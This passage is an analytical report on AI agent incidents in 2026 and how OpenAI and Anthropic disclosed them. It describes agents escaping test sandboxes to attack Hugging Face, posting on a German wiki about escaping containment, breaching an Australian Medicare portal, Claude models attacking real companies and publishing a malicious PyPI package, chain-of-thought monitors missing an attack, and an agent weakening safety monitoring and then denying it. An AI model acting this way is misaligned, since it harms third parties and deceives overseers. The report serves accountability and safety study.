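Jake Williams focuses on 5 and 6 July in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an article published by IANS, a security advisory firm he works with. He says OpenAI's security team knew that agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt, and he calls this "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI's account of those days partly supports him, because it lists several repairs and restrictions but mentions no new monitoring. However,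 negligence is also a legal term, and a court would want to know what the team considered and why it decided as it did, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

Jessica Hebenstreit, another of the firm's experts, told IANS that OpenAI urges defenders to learn from the incident but doesn't describe what they can do. Her criticism is a little harsh, because the report recommends overlapping, independent controls and constant testing by AI agents. But the report gives companies little help in deciding which control to buy or build first.

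The practitioners are right that OpenAI could have prevented this break-in by familiar means, but they explain how the agents got out better than why they tried. A human tester who finds a way out of a practice network does not normally use it to attack another company. Horatau's advice does address motive, since designing a sandbox for hostile code means treating the lab's own model as a possible attacker.

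### The case that the motives matter more

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, believes that a lab that focuses only on securing its test environments is fighting a "losing battle". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she says that agents will be much more capable in six months and that agents with the same motives will look for holes again. The rebuilt server failed within two days, which supports her view, although that server was a hurried repair and OpenAI's later changes are much broader.

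Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more pessimistic a month before the August documents came out. She wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers "still don't know how to prevent it". She must mean the behaviour rather than the route, because engineers already know how to cut off a package server.

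The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the most detailed version of the argument in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He praises parts of the plan but thinks OpenAI wrongly regards the problem as mostly "prosaic", a matter of ordinary faults. He argues that impossible tasks will always get into training by mistake and that developers will always want persistent models, so a plan for alignment has to work even when the engineers have made errors. He also warns that developers who rely too heavily on monitoring models' reasoning may indirectly teach the models to hide it.

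OpenAI does not deny that motives matter. Its blog post lists four patterns of misaligned behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. OpenAI also acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one, and says it prioritises techniques that would work against unfamiliar problems. Its strongest concession is that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold in late August while it sought "more evidence of alignment". This implies that OpenAI does not consider a better sandbox enough. It did not say what evidence would be sufficient to start the run.

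The agents' reasoning partly supports both OpenAI and its critics. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part, with one reasoning, "clearly unethical. We won't." So the models had learned some relevant limits, and training might strengthen them. But refusal seems to have been uncommon, since METR and Redwood found that more than 90 percent of the agents already established on the board soon joined the attack. OpenAI does not report how many agents refused, or whether those that did had easier tasks, smaller budgets or different instructions. This information would help show whether training can fix the problem or whether agents behave well mostly when they have no reason to cheat.

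The two critics disagree about what was new, but a lab could act on both criticisms. Better isolation reduces the harm a badly motivated agent can do and gives researchers time to work on its motives. The critics' main disagreement is over when dangerous tests can resume. Horatau thinks a lab has met the usual standard if it builds a proper sandbox and monitors it, while Cotra thinks that protection may last only until the next generation of models.

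### What an action plan can leave out

Engineering language is more practical than a phrase like "watershed moment" because it identifies faults that can be fixed. One team can remove a shared login, and another can try to break the replacement. A time limit also gives outsiders a standard to hold OpenAI to. If agents in a future incident keep working for three hours after a severe alert, the public will know that the company missed that standard.

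In its August plan, OpenAI only partly uses these advantages. For incident response, it promises to identify which teams must take part and who may stop a run, but it does not say who is responsible for any of the repairs. Internal safety bodies and a board committee reviewed the plan, and OpenAI does not commit to publishing their later findings.

A list of technical faults also does little to account for decisions, such as those to continue testing on 27 June and resume it on 7 July, which remain unexplained. The two August documents differ slightly on responsibility. The report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have". The second wording is an admission of a mistake, not just of a missed opportunity.

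OpenAI explains in detail how rewards shaped its agents but says nothing comparable about its staff's incentives. It does not say whether anyone was under pressure to finish the tests, what the consequences of stopping them would have been, or whether the people on call would have expected their managers to support them if they had stopped a run and turned out to be wrong. Giving staff clearer authority to stop a run will help less if they expect to get into trouble for using it.

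OpenAI believes that agents began communicating in secret because of "generalization from multi-agent training", meaning that they had learned to cooperate where it was allowed and then did so where it was not. The technical term can make this guess look like an explanation. The guess is plausible, and OpenAI found rare cases of the behavior in training. But OpenAI does not report a direct test, which would be to train two similar models, one with the cooperative exercises and one without, and compare how often each model's agents leave messages for one another.

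## Later agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and how long disclosure took

OpenAI's August report covered a single break-in. Over the next two months, the public learned of other incidents in which OpenAI's agents had reached outside systems, some before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had meanwhile searched its records and found four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Few of the victims seem to have noticed anything, so they depended on the lab to tell them.

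### The wiki incident

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade before agents added roughly 17,000 posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the number at 18,000, posted under 3,700 invented names over six weeks. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, swapped test answers and discussed how to get out of their sandbox. They also suggested ways to impersonate the wiki's moderators and to attack the site with cross-site scripting, or planting code that runs in visitors' browsers.

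The pages were no longer on the site, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and acknowledged the need for more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Reuters had also reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and hidden it while they handled the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If so, they probably knew when OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

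OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model acted against its developers' intentions, and had already published similar examples. It had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, following the usual response procedure.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes security reporting, which normally assumes a malicious attacker and treats the system's operator as the victim, from safety reporting, which concerns harm that an AI system does to others. An agent that misuses a stranger's website doesn't fit the security pattern, because the operator is on the attacking side and possibly nobody intended an attack. The website's owner needs to know either way, and the warning usually can't wait until someone has time to write it up, as research findings can.

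The wiki incident also makes it harder to accept OpenAI's view that the Hugging Face attack came from a rare combination of events, because a different group of agents had already found a shared place to write and exchanged ways around their restrictions. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) described the two sequences of events as closely parallel. Two days later, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that outsiders had found more sites the agents had reached.

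### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model got into a Services Australia portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found that it could make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model opened both public and non-public files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the incident as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

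OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing older training and test activity after the Hugging Face attack. It notified Services Australia on 10 September in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, 84 days after the event and nearly four weeks after the discovery. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) compiles these dates from the *Guardian*, TechCrunch and OpenAI's own account.

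The government was not especially quick either. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show further delays and worries in Canberra.

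OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It was fair to keep conclusions from the public until the investigation was complete, but that was a poor reason to delay warning the people who run the server. The model had found a way in that needed no password, and coordinated vulnerability disclosure calls for reporting such a flaw promptly and privately. If the flaw was still open in August, someone else could have found it while Services Australia had no reason to look for it.

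The email was at least usable, because OpenAI named an affected page and a specific report on the portal. A direct call to the Signals Directorate would probably have saved several more days.

The Australian government announced the breach on 24 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Information Age reported in November that he considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government said it would investigate whether OpenAI had broken the law, and ministers released the email. The prime minister's department carried out a rapid review of the government's own arrangements. By November, Information Age had described plans for an AI crackdown.

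OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and promised to help develop ways for governments and AI developers to identify and disclose such incidents. It also committed money for cyber defence and a local response task force. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) drew attention to Altman's absence.

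OpenAI's wording softened slightly between the two apologies. In September it wrote that its models had accessed the websites in ways "they were not authorised to". Kwon told the committee that they had done so in ways "they were not directed to", which does not address permission. The first accounts mentioned four Australian government systems, but by 10 October OpenAI had notified the government of a sixth, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

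### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the timeline. Staff began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber tests the same day. By the next day they had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online. Anthropic sent notices to the three affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

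Irregular, the security testing company, had built all the tests involved, each with a fictional target. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look.

Claude Opus 4.7, looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, attacked the real company in four runs. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that the model used to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that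 the target was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It believed Claude had mostly mistaken real systems for simulated ones, and was somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of that interpretation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

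Its researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing the evidence to see whether the models would act differently. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped the first time, which looked encouraging, but it continued its attack in most of the reruns, so the first result may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

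According to a graphic in the September assessment, Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, but the July post had not mentioned any deletion. Anthropic doesn't name the affected company, so that company's users must rely on it to tell them about the incident.

The September assessment also added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic's July search missed a batch of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, an outside reviewer. Inviting METR therefore helped uncover the incident before the review began.

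Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else of similar or worse severity. Anthropic told the Australian committee in October that its review had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, as Bot Mutiny also reported.

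METR's agreement with Anthropic looks more generous than the terms OpenAI set in August. It covers transcripts from outside the incident dates, lets employees share confidential information, and runs for eight weeks with an option to extend. Anthropic also released the transcript of the PyPI attack, whereas OpenAI published only fragments of its agents' reasoning.

A government body has had a similar incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's corporate structure, points out that such incidents are not unique to OpenAI and names Meta as well as Anthropic.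 In July, Anthropic had encouraged other labs to search their records too; a lab that has not done so may have had incidents it does not know about.

### OpenAI's framework and its deadlines

After the wiki incident, OpenAI promised to set out rules for disclosing misalignment. It published them on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. In these cases models had hidden mistakes and made up data, according to Constantin's *Not solved* (2026). Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) says the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems. Such a process might have brought the agents' message board to senior staff's attention before the Hugging Face attack.

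The framework is voluntary. Press reports gave its deadlines as six and twelve business days, but how strict those deadlines are depends on which event they are counted from.

The Medicare breach is a useful test of the framework, although OpenAI had sent its email before the framework existed. If staff first noticed the access on Friday 14 August and the clock started then, the twelve business days would have ended on 1 September, nine days before OpenAI told Services Australia and more than three weeks before the public found out. If the clock started when staff finished investigating, OpenAI could have taken as long as it did and still met the deadline. The clock could also start when a company decides that an event is serious enough to report, but the company can delay that decision too.

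A deadline for warning a victim also differs from a deadline for publishing. Services Australia needed to know which server was affected before anyone had worked out why the model attacked it. Publishing then might have been harmful if the flaw had no fix.

OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October it described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported.

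### Why the number of published cases says little about the rate

Labs have far more material than people can read. At one minute each, the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's initial scan flagged would take one person about 77 years to read full-time. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says that reviewing its agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day. Axios reported on 26 September 2026 that tens of thousands of episodes were under review. People or models have to triage this material, deciding what deserves a closer look.

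Models can make this decision badly. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the fact, and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated and nobody could be harmed. Claude's review of the 9.2 million transcripts did find that attack, but Anthropic already knew about it. The same review could have missed an unknown case in which the agent's reasoning was just as convincing, and nobody would have had a list of such cases to check the results against.

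People also disagree about what counts as an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many regulators borrow, counts an event as an AI incident only if harm occurred. Pustozerova and colleagues note that other definitions include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Copying and deleting a company's records is an incident by any definition. Thousands of posts on a nearly abandoned wiki may have done little harm, but they showed other agents how to get around a sandbox. A model that invents data and is caught by a colleague an hour later may have harmed nobody. OpenAI's framework covers this last kind of behaviour, so its total of 19 can't sensibly be compared with Anthropic's four, all of which were break-ins.

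Even for break-ins, the total depends on how a lab groups them. Anthropic counted four attacks on the same company as one incident. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which is also usually counted as one incident. OpenAI's access to six Australian government sites could be counted as one incident or six.

The rate of break-ins also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's July search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The January case brings the total to seven, and dividing that by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives about one in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower. Most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, where Claude had much less opportunity or reason to attack anyone.

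Neither figure predicts how a model will behave in bad conditions. Anthropic built a test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of attempts, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. These rates are more informative than a count of past incidents, though Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to the real world.

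A lab that publishes more cases than another may be searching more thoroughly. Suppose two labs each have 100 serious incidents in a year. One checks all its records and publishes 40 cases, while the other checks a tenth of its records and publishes two. The more careful lab would appear to have 20 times as many incidents. Readers could correct for this if every lab reported how many records it had searched, how it chose them and what it considered too minor to publish. Anthropic reported how many records it had searched and described its method, but it did not say how many less severe cases it had set aside.

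Labs can find old incidents only if they still have the records. EU rules require certain AI logs to be kept for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues note may be too short to catch a slow attack. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and probably would never have found it if it had deleted transcripts after six months.

### Whether disclosure improved

Dashes in the table mark missing dates. All dates are in 2026.

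| Incident | Event | Discovery by the lab | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 9 to 13 July | 19 to 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the break-in itself | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Wiki incident | Six weeks earlier in the year | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters | — | 4 September by outsiders, 5 September by OpenAI |
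| Medicare breach | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 24 September by the government, 28 September by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's first six reports | In the six months before publication | — | — | 16 September |
| OpenAI's 19 cases | Mostly May and June | — | — | By 16 October |
| OpenAI's two monitoring cases | Shortly before publication | — | — | 20 October |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
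| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

OpenAI's first disclosure was its fastest, taking responsibility for the Hugging Face attack within two days of the company's own alert. The victim had already gone public, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed quiet. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare case, and the company took nearly four weeks to send an email about it. The wiki incident might have stayed private for longer if outsiders had not found the posts.

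Anthropic did better with its first three incidents. Its victims did not know about the break-ins either, and Anthropic began notifying them three days after it identified the incidents. It published three days later, and that speed is probably part of why its first explanation was wrong. The trade-off seems reasonable, because Anthropic labelled the account as its current understanding and later said what it had got wrong. Both companies were much slower at detection. Each took months to notice what its models had done, and started looking only after the Hugging Face attack.

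OpenAI's record has improved in one respect since the framework, because it now publishes behaviour that it would once have treated as a matter for researchers. On 20 October it did so before it had a satisfying explanation. But most of the cases in its series were already months old when it published them, and the decisions about the wiki and the Medicare portal came before the framework. It is still unclear how quickly OpenAI would now warn an outsider who doesn't know about a break-in.

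## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the backlog of unfixed software flaws

JFrog took about three weeks to fix the Artifactory flaws after OpenAI's first report in July 2026. Anthropic has been sending software makers thousands of such reports, and by November the makers had fixed about one in eight of the reported flaws.

Most of the reports come from work connected with Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The first 50 or so participating organisations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 more participants.

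Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and fix flaws in their own products without telling the public. Tech Brew reported that confidentiality agreements also limited what partners could share until Anthropic loosened the terms in May. Outsiders can follow only Anthropic's own search of open-source software, which had covered more than 1,000 projects by May.

### From a finding to a fix

Claude first produces a candidate flaw, which may be a crash or just a theory about how an attacker could get in. Anthropic passes some candidates to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how serious, and writes a report for the software's maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates directly to maintainers without that check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked to see every candidate. The process then follows the usual steps of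 coordinated disclosure.

On 2 November the public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gave these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by the firm | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

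Part of the backlog is at Anthropic. The firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic had reported by that route. Some of these were duplicates, and Anthropic may have reported others directly. But it acknowledges that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

The dashboard also has a ledger, with an entry for each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows only a date and a hash of the finding's details, which does not reveal the flaw. Once Anthropic sends the report, the entry also shows the finding's status and severity. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the software and normally releases the original details, so anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger.

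A company can publish a hash to commit itself to a claim before it can safely publish the evidence. A matching hash proves that Anthropic hasn't rewritten a finding, but it doesn't prove that the flaw is real or that the date is correct. The date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was published.

### Anthropic's time limits

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out how long software makers have to fix a flaw before the company publishes it. On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened most of these limits for future reports.

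| | Reports sent before 1 January 2027 | Reports sent from that date |
|---|---|---|
| High and critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Unanswered report goes to an outside coordinator | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Wait between a fix and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

A software maker that is working on a fix may get another 14 days, or another seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic will negotiate a schedule for software that is hard to update, such as software that runs critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard.

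The new limits do not cover findings that no person has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, noted that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those findings. The exemption could be large, because more than 60 percent of the reports sent so far went directly to maintainers, although Anthropic's staff may have reviewed some of them.

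Anthropic has not kept to its existing 90-day limit either. In June the security firm VulnCheck identified ten findings that were still secret after more than 90 days. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it was holding overdue reports of high- and critical-severity flaws, but did not say how many, and gave the software's maintainers 30 more days. The delay may well have protected users, but software makers have less reason to hurry if they see deadlines pass without consequence.

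### VulnCheck's review

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has been checking Glasswing's results against Anthropic's claims since April. He searches the public catalogue, security advisories, Linux kernel changes and the ledger for CVEs that he can attribute to Anthropic, and compares successive versions of the ledger. His latest review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found 217 entries marked fixed, only 15 more than in early September. He wrote that this "looks like a staggering failure".

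In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) broke down the rest of the ledger's 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 4,866 findings that were not marked fixed and had yet to report another 193. It had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419.

The figure of 217 undercounts fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with the dashboard's total of 629, which includes every reported flaw that maintainers are known to have fixed. The ledger may not mark an entry as fixed until the disclosure period ends, which would explain the gap. Garrity's own list of 442 CVEs also suggests an undercount, because makers usually publish a CVE along with a fix.

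Not all of the 4,866 open entries are neglected flaws. Maintainers may be working on some and may have fixed others without the ledger showing it. They may consider some too minor to matter, and may already know about others from someone else. Some may not be flaws, since Anthropic warns that its direct reports may contain false positives. Many are also recent. By Garrity's figures, Anthropic added more than half of the open entries to the ledger after 8 September, although it updates the ledger in batches and may have reported some of them earlier.

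Garrity also compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings, most of which nobody has checked. A fairer comparison is between fixes and reported flaws. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, or 6 percent, according to figures reproduced by Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security. By November the share had doubled to 12 percent, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix had risen from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Makers are fixing more than Garrity's count suggests, but Anthropic is reporting flaws much faster than they can fix them.

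Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, and counts already known flaws as withdrawals. Garrity therefore misreads the rise in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. The duplicates are still embarrassing, because Anthropic had already sent many of them out, so some maintainers probably had to read about the same bug more than once.

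He has a better case against Anthropic's "true positive" rate of 94.2 percent. The rate covers only the findings that the outside firms reviewed, about 17 percent of the total. It also counts bugs that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix, so a true positive may be of no use to the maintainer. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and, as Cornelißen points out, ends the review with an advertisement for its products. This may explain the review's harsh tone, but its underlying figures match Anthropic's.

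### The wider surge in recorded flaws

Glasswing accounts for a small part of the increase in recorded security flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) put the year's total at more than 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, according to Clubic.

The share of flaws that are exploited has held steady, but the number has roughly doubled because the total has grown. With 100,000 flaws, 1.4 percent is 1,400, while the same share of the 2025 total, which was less than half as large, would be fewer than 700. Defenders have to pick out those 1,400 from more than 98,000 others.

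This estimate counts only attacks that someone has noticed, and attackers have had little time to use the flaws published most recently. It is also an average over very different flaws. A flaw that lets a stranger read a website's database is much more attractive to attackers than one that crashes a program when it opens a damaged file.

Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs he attributes to Anthropic, and he argues from this that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. One of the two was a database flaw in the publishing software Ghost. At the general rate of 1.4 percent, attackers would have exploited about six of the 442. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in 20, so the difference is suggestive but not strong evidence. The low number could also be a sign of success, since attackers have less opportunity to use a flaw that the maker fixes before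 they learn of it.

### What the reports are like to receive

On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free, opt-in service that scans open-source projects' code and sends them its findings without human review. Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but reviewed only about 6,000, and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity", according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

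The projects that joined included curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. On 5 November its maintainers received a single email with 45 supposed security flaws and 23 ordinary bugs. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five of the 45 were security flaws, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, since its proposed change would have created the flaw it described. Garrity and Poireault had used an interim count in which the maintainers had rejected 19 of the first 34.

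Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five identified a security flaw. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities", though he acknowledged that curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. He also complained that the reports were too long. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. When he wrote, 11 of the bugs were still open. He said it would be reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

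Reports from other sources were already straining the curl project. According to Cornelißen, curl has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public since 26 October, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports. The change is meant to let more people help with the work.

Much of that work in open-source software is unpaid. Stenberg maintained curl as a hobby for 23 years before it became his full-time job. A volunteer with five free hours a week who needs two hours to check each report would take 18 weeks to check a batch of 45. That is longer than even Anthropic's old 90-day limit, and the volunteer would still have to write the fixes.

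Anthropic reported that a researcher at Mozilla, which employs staff to work on the Firefox browser, looked at a few findings Anthropic had checked by hand and then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each one. A large organisation may prefer to sort the findings itself, but a small one may need somebody else to do it.

Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment before his article appeared. In its November policy update, the company acknowledged that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It promised to include guidance with each report, and a patch where possible, and to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a project many findings. It offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to Claude. On its *OSS Scanner* page, Anthropic acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service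 only to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

Money is probably the most direct help with unpaid work. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Unlike free access to a model, a paid maintainer can also decide which bugs matter and deal with users.

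### Whether the old delays still make sense

Anthropic based its old policy on the assumptions that people write fixes at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. It argues that neither is still true, so delays should be shorter. It reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising but gives no figures.

The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find it. If that chance is 1 percent each month, waiting three months instead of one raises the total risk from 1 percent to about 3 percent. At 20 percent a month, the risk rises from 20 percent to 49 percent. Long secrecy protects users much less at the higher rate, because an attacker may well know about the flaw before the maker has fixed it.

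But publishing a flaw reveals it to every attacker at once. A shorter deadline helps mainly if it makes the fix arrive sooner, or if users can protect themselves without a fix, for example by turning off the affected feature. It might well speed up a large company that has been putting off the work. A volunteer who is already working through the reports as fast as possible cannot go faster, so more flaws would probably be published without a fix. Zorz pointed out that the overdue reports had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one for serious flaws.

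Models could shorten the work by writing the fixes, but their fixes are not yet reliable. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws. Few of the patches closed every known route for an attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Stronger models have come out since, and simpler flaws are presumably easier to fix. Still, the paper's results and Stenberg's experience suggest that a maintainer needs time to check a patch, even if a model wrote it in minutes.

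The case for a shorter wait after a fix is stronger. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program, and a capable model can probably work out the flaw from the difference. Withholding the technical details for 45 days therefore protects users less than it once did. But users have more fixes to install than before, and a shorter wait would give those who fall behind less time before the full details come out.

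Anthropic's reasoning also applies to its own backlog. The risk that someone else will find a flaw exists from the moment Claude finds it, but the deadline starts only when Anthropic tells the maintainer. Until then, Anthropic promises only to notify makers "as soon as possible". It could set itself a limit for reporting confirmed findings and pay for enough reviewers to meet it. Meeting the limit by sending more findings without review would shift the backlog to the maintainers.

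## Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic and the rules for outside researchers

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic finds flaws in other organisations' software. In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had got into Anthropic's own internal business systems. Both companies agree that this happened, but they disagree about how serious it was and whether Cathedral followed Anthropic's rules for outside researchers.

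### The two accounts

Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to the US government and companies. The *Washington Post* reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report on Anthropic and published the story on 26 October. According to the draft, Cathedral's agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's systems through flaws in third-party business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

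Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach source code, users' conversations with Claude or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

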